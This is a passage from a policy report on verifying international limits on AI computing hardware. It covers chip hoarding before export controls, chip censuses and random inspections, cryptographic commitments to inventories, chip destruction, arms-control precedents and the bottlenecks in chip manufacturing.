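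| Re-running work | Code and data must enter another facility | Records may be false or incomplete | A few years for a full system (Harack and colleagues) |

The owner would probably reject firmware licensing. Its chips already run Nvidia's firmware, but the licensing update would give a foreign regulator the power to stop them. Petrie suggests that several regulators could share control of the licenses, which would prevent one rival from withholding them alone. Nvidia would still have to write and sign the update, though, and the owner would have to trust that it contained nothing else. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the manufacturer to another party, but that would help only if the two states could agree on that party.

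Attestation is easier to accept because it doesn't give anyone control over the cluster. Nvidia also supports checking the signatures without an internet connection, so the chips need not contact its servers. But the owner might worry that Nvidia could certify a false key and make it look as if the owner had cheated, while the other side might worry that the owner could extract a real key from one of its chips. Attestation would therefore be useful as supporting evidence, but neither side should base the agreement on it.

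Devices designed by both states would be more credible. Harack and colleagues note that these devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the states could produce them together in older factories. Each side could then take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. A 5% increase in cost, which *Technical Options* considers tolerable when regulation requires it, would provide $75 million for the whole cluster, or $1,500 per chip. The owner would still have reason to prefer sensors and taps that only observe, since a processor that all data must pass through could halt work.

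The most acceptable package would leave the chips unchanged and surround them with equipment that both sides can examine. Inspectors would count the chips, seal the building and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though inspections take a lot of labor and are not continuous. The cameras, along with power meters and limited connections, would cover the time between visits. The tap and the re-running of samples could follow once engineers had built and tested them.

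Whether the other side would believe the results depends on the threshold. Suppose the power meters could account for only 95% of the cluster's work. The remaining 5%, equal to the output of 2,500 H100s, could reach about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly eight times the limit in the strictest proposed ban, but below the limits in the other three. Dividing the cluster into groups of 128 chips would help, because the missing 5% would be spread over about 390 groups, or roughly six chips' worth in each, with only slow links between groups. The package could give fairly strong evidence against a very large secret training run, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning or running a forbidden model, which need far fewer chips.

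### Removing the controls and withholding the chips

Most of these measures, including taps, sensors, signed records and repeated computations, help verify what a state does but leave its chips able to do forbidden work. Limiting connections restricts the chips, but only until the owner reconnects the cables. A chip that worked before a device was attached will usually work again after the device is removed. If the state in the example left the agreement openly, it could remove the equipment and soon have its full 50,000 H100s back, although the other parties would know.

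Only firmware licensing and enclosures that disable the chip could keep working after the owner withdraws its consent. A distrustful state has most reason to refuse these measures, because accepting them would give others lasting power over hardware that it already controls completely. With new chips, the seller can at least make accepting such controls a condition of sale.

Every retrofit also requires the owner to present the chip. Inspectors cannot attach a device to a chip they have never seen, and a firmware update does not reach a chip that stays offline. Rollback protection prevents a return to old firmware only after the owner has installed the new version. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of warranties and future purchases, but this gives little leverage over smuggled chips, whose owners already do without Nvidia's support.

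If the state in the example had 60,000 H100s and declared 50,000, every measurement at the declared site could be accurate and every repeated computation could match. The other 10,000 chips could still repeat GPT-4's training run elsewhere within 90 days.

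## Buying chips before an agreement takes effect

The easiest time for a state to get the 10,000 undeclared chips in that example is before the agreement takes effect, when buying them breaks no rule. Hoarding means acquiring chips, or parts for them, because the buyer expects a restriction. Ordinary growth consists of purchases the buyer would have made anyway, and smuggling takes place once a restriction is in force. Purchase dates are enough to distinguish hoarding from smuggling, but distinguishing it from ordinary growth requires knowing why the buyer placed the order, which is rarely clear from sales figures.

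A state can stockpile chips while an agreement is being negotiated, because talks between governments are slow and visible, and purchases stay legal until the baseline date, the date for which the parties agree to declare their holdings. Even one government acting alone can be slow. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US officials knew by December 2022 that chips Nvidia had modified for China were undermining the first export controls. They did not ban those chips until October 2023.

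A state also loses little by hoarding chips. If the talks collapse, it still has useful chips, and if they succeed, it may have chips its rival doesn't know about. A state that intends to comply might still buy early because it suspects its rival of doing so.

### What buyers did before export controls

The best evidence on early buying comes from US export controls, because Chinese companies expected several of them months ahead. It shows how fast buyers react to a coming restriction, but less about concealment, since most of these companies bought chips openly for their own business and had no inventory declaration to falsify.

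The modified chips were the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year. In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, including some 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, attributes the orders to fear of new rules. Nvidia responded, in Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that such companies spend billions every year and often order many months ahead. Both explanations could be true. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers received about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the ban.

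The next case was the H20, Nvidia's later chip for China. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies asked for about a million of them, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. An executive at a Chinese technology company said the chip was legal and performed well, so "why not?" Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts Chinese orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more.

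Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter before the US government required an export license on 9 April, and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). The $7.1 billion total is roughly double the quarterly average for 2024, when analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s for $12 billion. However, Fortune (2025) links the surge in orders to demand for DeepSeek's models, so hoarding explains only part of the increase.

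Buyers had more success with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei, Baidu and others began stockpiling Samsung's HBM in early 2024, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to a source quoted by the Taipei Times (2024). CSIS says the US plan to restrict HBM leaked in August, four months before the rule. IFP, another American think tank, puts the gap at nearly six months.

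The US announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM during that month. They put China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. These estimates come from an analysis firm, but CSIS's industry sources also describe a stockpile large enough for at least a year of Huawei's planned production.

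Huawei also built up a stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The US had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020, so this was smuggling by the definition above, but it is relevant here because the stock outlasted the supply route. Huawei reportedly ordered the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, though TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) notes that Sophgo denied any connection. The research firm TechInsights exposed the scheme when it took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*.

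Officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. Each 910C needs two dies, and CSIS's sources say about a quarter of the chips fail during packaging. The table converts these purchases into H100e, using ChinaTalk's figures for each chip's speed.

| What Chinese buyers acquired | When | Quantity | Approximate capacity (H100e) |
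|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | November 2022 to October 2023 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| H20 chips | Late January to early April 2025 | 380,000 | 57,000 |
| HBM stacks | Mostly before 2025 | 13 million | Up to 1.2 million, inside 910Cs |
| TSMC-made dies | Until October 2024 | 2 to 2.9 million | 580,000 to 830,000, inside 910Cs |

The last two rows overlap because each 910C needs both dies and memory. Even so, the parts represented more computing capacity than the finished chips. An inventory at the end of 2024 that counted only finished accelerators would have missed most of this capacity, so a baseline has to include dies and memory too.

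### What a hoard costs and how long it lasts

At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. If they sit in storage, the owner loses the work they could have done, plus about $150 million a year in interest at 5%. A government could afford that, but dies are much cheaper to hoard. Wccftech reports an estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's chips through Sophgo, or at most $250 per die. The buyer must still pay for memory and packaging.

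Chips can also be used while they are being stockpiled. Tencent said in late 2023 that it had enough H800s for "at least a couple more generations" of its AI model, according to the South China Morning Post. In May 2025 it still had enough high-end chips for a few more generations, as KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"* reports. By then it was also using the stockpile to improve its advertising and games, according to Caixin's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). A state could let companies use its extra chips in the same way and hide them just before the baseline date. This would save money, but more people would know that the chips existed.

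Hoarded parts can become outdated. Most of the Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E, which was one generation behind HBM3 and two behind the best memory of 2024, according to Asia Times. But a restriction can also make old stock more valuable, because replacements become scarce. A Shenzhen broker claimed that the price of one unit of newer HBM rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*).

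The main way a hoard loses value is that everyone else keeps buying. Suppose a hoard can initially do a fraction s of the computation in the largest training runs, and that it stops mattering when this falls to a fraction m. If the largest runs grow by a factor G each year, the hoard's useful life in years is

L = ln(s/m) / ln(G)

A hoard might initially match the largest training runs (s = 1) and stop mattering once it is a tenth of their size (m = 0.1). It would then last 1.4 years if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, or 5.7 years if they grow 1.5-fold a year. If an agreement stops the largest runs from growing, G is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives no limit on how long the hoard matters. In that case, only chip failures reduce the hoard's value, while better algorithms increase it.

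A strict agreement may even make a hidden stockpile more powerful relative to the computing other states are allowed to do, starting the day it takes effect. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could do about 310 times the training computation that Scher and colleagues' draft allows, and that ratio would hold as long as the chips worked and the limit didn't change. States therefore have the strongest reason to falsify the baseline count of their chips under the agreements that most need it to be accurate.

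### Diverting 5% for 18 months

Suppose two states announce talks, and one of them secretly diverts 5% of its chip purchases for the next 18 months. If it buys q H100-equivalents (H100e) per quarter, over those six quarters it diverts 0.05 × 6 × q, or 0.3q. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, which Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives as 65.5% of the total for the companies it covers, so those companies together shipped about 4.5 million.

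If the cheating state receives 72% of these shipments, the estimated American share of capacity sold since 2022, it buys about 3.25 million H100e per quarter and diverts about 980,000. The diverted amount is three times what it would need to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training limit in any of the proposals, in 90 days. If shipments have since grown 2.5-fold a year, a state that started at the end of 2026 would divert about 2.4 million, even if its purchases then stopped growing.

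A state in China's position would collect much less. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100e that quarter, and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 adds about 78,000 per quarter. Collecting five percent of this combined supply for 18 months would yield 63,000 H100e. This figure is probably low because it leaves out other Chinese manufacturers. In theory, these chips could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or three times the estimate for GPT-5.

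Public estimates are too uncertain to reveal either hoard. The uncertainty about Google's chips alone exceeds 980,000 H100e, and the uncertainty about China's total is about 20 times 63,000. Sales records by country could also mislead. In Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped there, according to KrASIA.

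Inspectors would have to follow individual chips. They could compare the manufacturer's list of serial numbers with customs declarations, the buyer's delivery records and the data center's installation records. Diverted chips would show up as delivered but never installed. But diverting 5% of purchases over 78 weeks would produce a hoard of only about four weeks' worth of chips, so at any one moment the whole hoard could look like a four-week delay in installation. The inspectors would need to check whether the same serial numbers were still missing months later.

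Serial numbers can also be faked. CSIS cites an investigation which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. The digital certificates inside Nvidia's newer chips would be harder to copy than a label. Electricity bills would not help much, because a 5% shortfall is smaller than the normal variation in how heavily chips are used. If the state makes its own chips, it controls nearly all these records.

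### Closing the window

Negotiators could choose a baseline date in the past, such as the day before they announced the talks. Each party would then have to account for every chip it had bought since that date, so a late purchase would earn it no extra allowance. But if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, about 75% of the world's chips would be newer than a baseline date 18 months back. Almost all of them would come from ordinary growth, and no government would agree to give them up. The parties could still demand records for these chips, but the date alone would not stop a state that was willing to lie. Buyers might also start earlier, as the HBM buyers did months before the American plan leaked.

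Manufacturers could start registering every chip sale now, well before any talks, so that the records exist before anyone has a strong reason to falsify them. Epoch AI estimates that five chip designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, so a few companies could do most of the registering. Governments could keep the registries secret and publish only a hash of them each month, which would prevent anyone from rewriting old entries unnoticed.

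But a hash cannot reveal a sale that a manufacturer left out from the start, and neither China nor the United States would have reason to trust a registry run by the other. A registry that listed only first buyers would have named Sophgo, not Huawei, as the customer for the TSMC dies. A useful registry would have to track resales and include dies and memory. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, which would make unrecorded production harder.

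The parties could also freeze purchases while they negotiate. The American rules suggest that a freeze works if it has no grace period. The H20 license requirement stopped $2.5 billion of shipments in one quarter, whereas the HBM rule gave buyers months of warning and then nearly a month to take deliveries. Governments can also tell their own companies not to buy chips. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for one Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

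A freeze on all AI chips would reduce computing capacity much more. After 18 months, the world would have only about a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have had. The state that was behind would see the freeze as locking in its rival's lead, and its rival could benefit from dragging out the talks. If factories kept running, unsold chips would pile up at the manufacturers, and someone would have to guard them. Supplier countries would also have to act on the same day. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls on chipmaking tools six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to place rush orders.

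An amnesty would encourage an honest government to report chips it finds after signing, such as smuggled ones in private hands, because it wouldn't be punished for correcting its declaration. But it would also let a dishonest state hide chips and declare them only when discovery seemed likely. The parties could discourage this by ending the amnesty after a fixed period, excluding chips that inspectors find first, and requiring owners to retrofit or destroy any chips declared late. That requirement would make owners less willing to come forward, unless the government paid them for the chips.

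## Declaring chip inventories and destroying old chips

An amnesty, a purchase freeze or a retrofit can only begin once each party has listed the chips it holds. The other parties then need to know whether the list is correct and complete. It is correct if every chip on it exists and its model and location are as declared, and complete if the state has no other chips. Inspectors can confirm that the list is correct by visiting the declared sites, but those visits can't show that it is complete, because undeclared chips may be somewhere the inspectors have no reason to go.

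The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, at first concentrated its inspections on facilities that states had declared. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency has since based its checks on everything it knows about a state's nuclear capabilities.

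An accurate list is still some evidence that the state has declared all its chips. The state cannot quietly move a chip into a hidden cluster once inspectors have found it and are monitoring it, and errors in the list are a reason to doubt that it is complete. But a state that planned to cheat would take care to make its list accurate.

### A chip census, step by step

A chip census would start with the manufacturers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, thinks monitors could count new AI chips fairly easily by watching production lines, since fewer than two dozen factories could make suitably advanced chips in 2023. For chips already made, the parties would need old records of how many silicon wafers each factory processed, how many dies it cut from them and how many chips passed the final tests. A factory could hide working chips by recording them as rejects. If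 it packaged a million chips and reported that 25% had failed when only 20% had, it would have 50,000 undeclared working chips.

The next step is to trace the chips to their owners. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Lenovo. Shavit suggests that if chips or unfinished parts go missing, the last recorded holder should be responsible for them. However, much of the trade passes through small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip through these resellers, so they propose tracing a random sample. They still rate document checks as a weak method, because sellers can forge documents.

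The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register and count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not explain a missing chip by saying that it had failed.

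The parties can then compare the two sets of records. Suppose manufacturers delivered a million chips of one model to a country. Owners there declare 930,000, resellers document exporting 40,000, and recyclers document scrapping 10,000. That leaves 20,000 chips unaccounted for. Some may have broken and been thrown away without paperwork, and others may be in a hidden building. The parties can start tracing them from their serial numbers and last known holders.

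Customs records offer another check. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that if a country imports far more chips than its declared data centers need, it probably has undeclared ones. They add that a country could avoid this check by making its own chips or using older ones.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most optimistic assessment of such a census. It tentatively judges that a system combining the accounts with inspections, cameras, satellite images and factory monitoring would be highly reliable. It argues that a chip at an undeclared site must either have been made in secret or have left a declared site, and monitors would be watching for both. This works for chips that monitors have followed since the factory. But a chip that a broker smuggled in 2024 was never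 at a declared site, so its only trace may be an old sales record, and the suspected state may control that record.

### What random inspections can find

Inspectors don't need to see every chip on the register. As with the re-running of declared work, they can check a random sample, here by asking the owner to produce the chips behind certain entries. If they check a fraction p of all entries, and n entries are false, the probability that they pick at least one false entry is

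1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for a related task, testing newly made FlexHEG devices for sabotage. If testers examine one device in 1,000 and a saboteur has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is 63%. The same calculation applies when an owner's register lists chips that are really somewhere else.

| False entries on the register | Chance of finding one if inspectors check 0.1% | Chance if they check 1% |
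|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If inspectors check a fresh 0.1% sample each month, their chance of finding at least one of 100 false entries rises to 70% over a year. For a register of 10 million chips, that would mean 120,000 checks a year. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, including a search for signs of tampering, so about 120 inspectors could do the job. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

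The formula assumes that every chip has the same chance, p, of being selected. A chip that isn't on the register can't be selected, so p is zero and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero however large n is. Inspecting a random 0.1% of listed chips would almost certainly catch a state that had listed 10,000 chips falsely, but would never catch one that had left 10,000 chips off the list. Random inspection therefore gives a cheating state a reason to omit chips rather than misreport them.

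Inspectors can look for undeclared chips at the sites they visit. Baker proposes that they count everything in the server rooms, compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody carries chips out during the visit. Finding chips in undeclared buildings is a job more for intelligence agencies than for a census.

A chip listed in a declaration may be a fake. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro smuggling case shipped servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the serial number for a quick first check, then switching the chip on and having it sign a message with its built-in cryptographic key. Chips too old to have such a key would need another test, such as running a calculation at the speed expected of that model.

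Inspectors could also require an owner to send a particular chip to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald call these random return requests, and they would make it useless to stage a fake server room. Operators already replace chips that fail, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. The proposal concerns US export controls and uses American embassies as the receiving offices, so two rival states would have to agree on neutral ones. A return request also shows only that the owner can get hold of the chip quickly, which would be possible even if it were kept in a secret building an hour's drive away.

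### Declaring now and revealing later

A complete register also reveals a state's computing power, including whatever its military uses. A government might refuse to hand it over early in the talks, when it does not know whether they will succeed. But if it waits, it has more time to decide what to leave out of the register.

A cryptographic commitment would let the state lock in its list without showing it. The state adds a long random number to each entry and computes a hash of the result, which does not reveal the entry. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random number a rival could hash every plausible entry until one matched. The state then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it gives to the other parties.

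Later, inspectors choose a position on the list. The state reveals that entry with its random number and, for a list of a million chips, about 20 of the intermediate hashes. The inspectors use these to recompute the final hash and check that it matches the one they received at the start. The state therefore cannot alter an entry after learning which one they want to see. It could also reveal the list one site at a time and leave the military sites until last, when the other side has revealed a similar share of its own. Shavit proposes the same order for records of AI training runs, with the developer handing over hashes first and the data later, inside a secure facility.

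Like a hashed sales registry, a commitment cannot reveal what the state left out from the start, but it makes an omission harder to cover up. If an informant later reveals a cluster of 2,000 chips, the state has to open the entries for those chips in its original list or admit that it didn't list them. Without a commitment, it could write the entries after the discovery and claim that they had always existed. The state could still make honest corrections, but everyone could see that they were additions and when it made them.

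### Moving chips into monitored buildings

Scher and colleagues propose going beyond a register and concentrating nearly all AI chips in buildings that inspectors can monitor. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where they are if their owners add the necessary security. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100e would have to move to a shared facility. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already use rented ones.

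Their reason is that today's chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring, and they see no feasible alternative at present except destroying all existing AI chips. Concentrating chips also makes them easier for other parties to disable if a state breaks the agreement. That deters cheating, but it gives a government that fears attack a strong reason to keep its chips spread out.

Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100 H100e, would take up to two years, even though the draft's text gives states 120 days to find and move every cluster above 16.

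Some chips will be in a monitored building where the monitors can't tell what the chips are doing. The draft requires the owner to switch these chips off, and inspectors or instruments would continually confirm that they stay off. Owners of declared older chips that nobody manages to retrofit would therefore lose the use of them until someone finds a way to monitor them.

Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but these steps would not expose a government that sabotages its own search for chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation may not give enough assurance in that case, so they also rely on intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites.

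### Storing, disabling or destroying a chip

Switching a chip off is the mildest of four ways to take it out of use. The times in the table are rough guesses for a state that has kept its buildings and staff.

| Measure | Time to reverse it | What the owner loses | What inspectors have to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off in place | Hours | Use of the chips and the building | The power stays off |
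| Storage under seal | Days to weeks | Use of the chips | The crates hold real chips and the seals are intact |
| Disablement | Never, if the damage is thorough | The chips, except for usable parts | The damage is real, though it may be invisible |
| Destruction | Never | The chips | The chips were genuine and the fragments are useless |

Powering chips off is the cheapest measure but leaves the most danger. If a state switched 50,000 H100s back on, they could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of the strictest proposed ban in about 14 hours. Storing the chips under seal adds the time needed to put them back into servers, and broken seals would warn the other parties. But under either measure, the state keeps all its chips if it withdraws from the agreement.

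Baker suggests that storage could replace destruction if it lasts until the chips are obsolete. This makes sense while other states keep building faster chips and training larger models. If the agreement freezes training, the stored chips do not become obsolete and would have to stay in storage for as long as the agreement lasts.

There are quick ways to disable a chip, such as sending too much voltage through the processor, but a disabled chip looks the same as a working one, and the parts around the processor may survive. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 disabled H100s would contain half a million stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so these would be enough for about 62,000 new processors if they survived removal and Huawei redesigned its chip to accept them. Removing a stack intact is difficult because it sits on the same base as the processor,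 but a state cut off from new memory has good reason to try. Undamaged dies from chips with faulty packaging could also be worth salvaging.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission, and inspectors would certify each destruction. To be safe, the destruction method has to break up the processor and every memory stack, for instance by shredding the whole package into small pieces.

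A state could also fake destruction by handing over replicas or chips that had already failed, and keeping the working ones. To prevent this, inspectors would want to see each chip run and sign a message, keep it in view until it was shredded, and then examine the fragments. With large batches, they could test a random sample just before shredding. Baker proposes having both inspectors and automatic cameras at the destruction sites.

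### Three arms-control precedents

South Africa offers the best evidence that outsiders can check whether a declaration is complete. It built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, dismantled them, and in 1991 joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. The highly enriched uranium for the weapons had come from a single plant, so inspectors could use its operating records, which covered more than a decade, to calculate how much it could have produced, since the uranium going in must equal the product plus the waste. They first found an apparent discrepancy, but after more work on the records they judged the declared amounts consistent with the plant's output. The government also gave inspectors unusually wide access, although it did not reveal the weapons program until March 1993. The process took about two years.

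Google's chips come close to meeting these conditions, since one company orders them all and knows where they went. The chips in China don't, because they came from many suppliers, and the brokers who smuggled some of them had good reason not to keep records. Chip production also has no equivalent of the uranium balance, because reject rates vary and a factory can misstate them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good record of getting states to destroy what they declare. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities, most of which states have verifiably destroyed. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. In January 2016 the OPCW, which oversees the convention, announced that the declared stockpile had been destroyed. But in April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a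 joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By late 2024, OPCW experts had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration and resolved only seven.

Inspectors could verify the destruction of every declared chip and still leave a state with a hidden stockpile if its declaration were incomplete. If China declared the low estimate of its holdings and the high estimate were true, it would keep the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s. If other states had destroyed their own older chips in return, the hidden chips would give China a larger advantage than before.

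The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed by NATO and Warsaw Pact states, shows that governments will destroy valuable equipment in large numbers. It allowed each side 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armored vehicles, and also limited aircraft and helicopters. States had 40 months to remove the excess, with targets of 25% after 16 months and 60% after 28. They destroyed or converted more than 50,000 items using methods the treaty set out in detail, and inspectors could watch.

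However, the treaty covered only the area west of the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 items east of them before it signed. After other governments protested, it promised to destroy about 14,500 of the items there. A state preparing for a chip agreement could similarly ship accelerators, which are much easier to move than tanks, to a country that did not plan to join.

Chips are also harder to handle because they are small and numerous. Countries removed about 1,250 items a month under the European treaty. At that pace, it would take more than 200 years to destroy the roughly 3.2 million AI chips that Chinese customers had legally bought by the end of 2025. But shredding a chip is much faster than cutting up a tank, so the pace would probably depend on how long it takes to check each chip's identity.

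Chips also earn money. Surplus tanks have few civilian uses and nerve agents have none, but an accelerator that could train a forbidden model may be used by a law-abiding company to serve its customers, and that company would resist the chip's destruction. Obsolescence reduces this problem a little, because a chip loses much of its commercial value within several years, while a tank can serve for decades. A government that waits will pay owners less for each old chip, but the chip will remain available for forbidden work in the meantime.

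### Who loses most when old chips go

American companies would lose the most computing power, since five of them own about 14 million of the world's 20 million H100e. But they could also replace it fastest. If the world kept adding about 4.5 million H100e per quarter, as it did in late 2025, and the United States received 72% of them, it could replace those 14 million in a little over a year. At its late-2025 rate of 132,000 H100e per quarter, Huawei would need nearly three and a half years to replace the 1.8 million H100e inside China, though other Chinese manufacturers would shorten this somewhat.

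A rule that looks neutral could have the same bias. Suppose the parties agreed to destroy every chip more than three years old. If American capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year and Chinese capacity 1.5-fold, the United States would give up about 6% of its capacity and China about 30%. Within each country, the rule would hurt universities and small companies most, because they are more likely to buy used chips.

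Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, or offer benefits such as cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Buying all 1.8 million H100e in China would cost $54 billion at $30,000 each, the price of a new H100, though used chips should cost less.

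Money would satisfy many companies, but it would not compensate a state that cannot buy replacements. Export controls keep China from buying the best American chips, so a cash payment would leave it with less computing power and few ways to get it back. Giving it covered chips in exchange for its old ones would address this. The exchange would take 720,000 of Nvidia's B200s, each equal to 2.5 H100e, which is less than two months of the company's output in late 2025. Under the European treaty, richer NATO members similarly gave newer tanks to poorer allies, who then destroyed their older ones.

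The United States would have to lift some of its export controls to make such an offer. It would also give China better chips than it took away, because newer chips use less electricity for the same work and usually have more memory. To correct for this, China could receive less than one H100e for each one it surrendered. China might accept replacements that only report on their use but refuse any that others could switch off.

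An exchange would probably make the census more complete, mainly by bringing in undeclared chips from private owners. The owner of smuggled H100s cannot get them serviced by Nvidia and might trade them for new chips with a warranty. A government that keeps a secret stockpile for forbidden training wants chips without the agreement's hardware mechanism, so it would have little reason to trade them in.

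Nobody can make the exchange yet because no covered chips are on sale, and they may take most of a decade to become common. In the meantime, the parties could seal their old chips and destroy each batch only when its replacements arrive. Neither side would have to give up its chips first, but the sealed chips would still be usable if the agreement collapsed.

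## What it takes to make AI chips outside an agreement

A state that gave up all its older chips could still make new ones that the agreement doesn't cover. Few states can do this today, because making an AI accelerator takes several steps and a handful of firms dominate most of them. A state would have to carry out each step itself or find a supplier willing to help.

### From a design to a cluster

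Production starts with a design, which specifies billions of transistors and the wires between them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and designers everywhere rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A state without access to these firms needs its own engineers, design tools and software for programming the chip. Design is the easiest step to hide because it produces only files.

A factory, or fab, then prints the design on silicon wafers 30 centimeters across. It coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects one layer of the pattern onto it through a mask, etches the pattern into the surface and adds new material. Repeating this for dozens of layers takes about three months. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants could run the process behind most AI chips in 2025. Besides ASML, the main equipment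 suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A state that cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines can use older deep-ultraviolet ones and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines. This is slower and ruins more chips, but TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV machines.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate factories. The manufacturer thins several memory dies, stacks them and connects them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. A state that cannot buy from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron has to build a modern memory factory and master the stacking process.

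In advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging with comparable scale and yield (the share of products that work). Finally, companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, which data-center operators link with network equipment, much of it from Nvidia and Broadcom. Server assembly is the easiest physical step to replace because many firms can do it.

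### The scarcest part sets the output

The number of finished chips depends on which input runs out first. Suppose that in a year a state has D working processor dies and M memory stacks, and can package K chips. If each chip needs d dies and m stacks, and a share y of the chips survives packaging, the number of finished chips is

F = y × min(D/d, M/m, K)

For example, a state might make 2 million working dies and 3.2 million memory stacks and be able to package 600,000 chips. Its chip needs two dies and eight stacks, like Huawei's Ascend 910C, and a quarter of the chips fail during packaging. The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row shows the effect of changing one thing.

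| Change | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Chips the packaging allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Twice as many dies | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Twice as much memory | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Four stacks per chip | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |

Memory supply limits chip output at first, so making more dies doesn't increase it. Doubling the memory supply raises output by only 50%, because packaging then becomes the limit. At the 910C's speed, 300,000 chips have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

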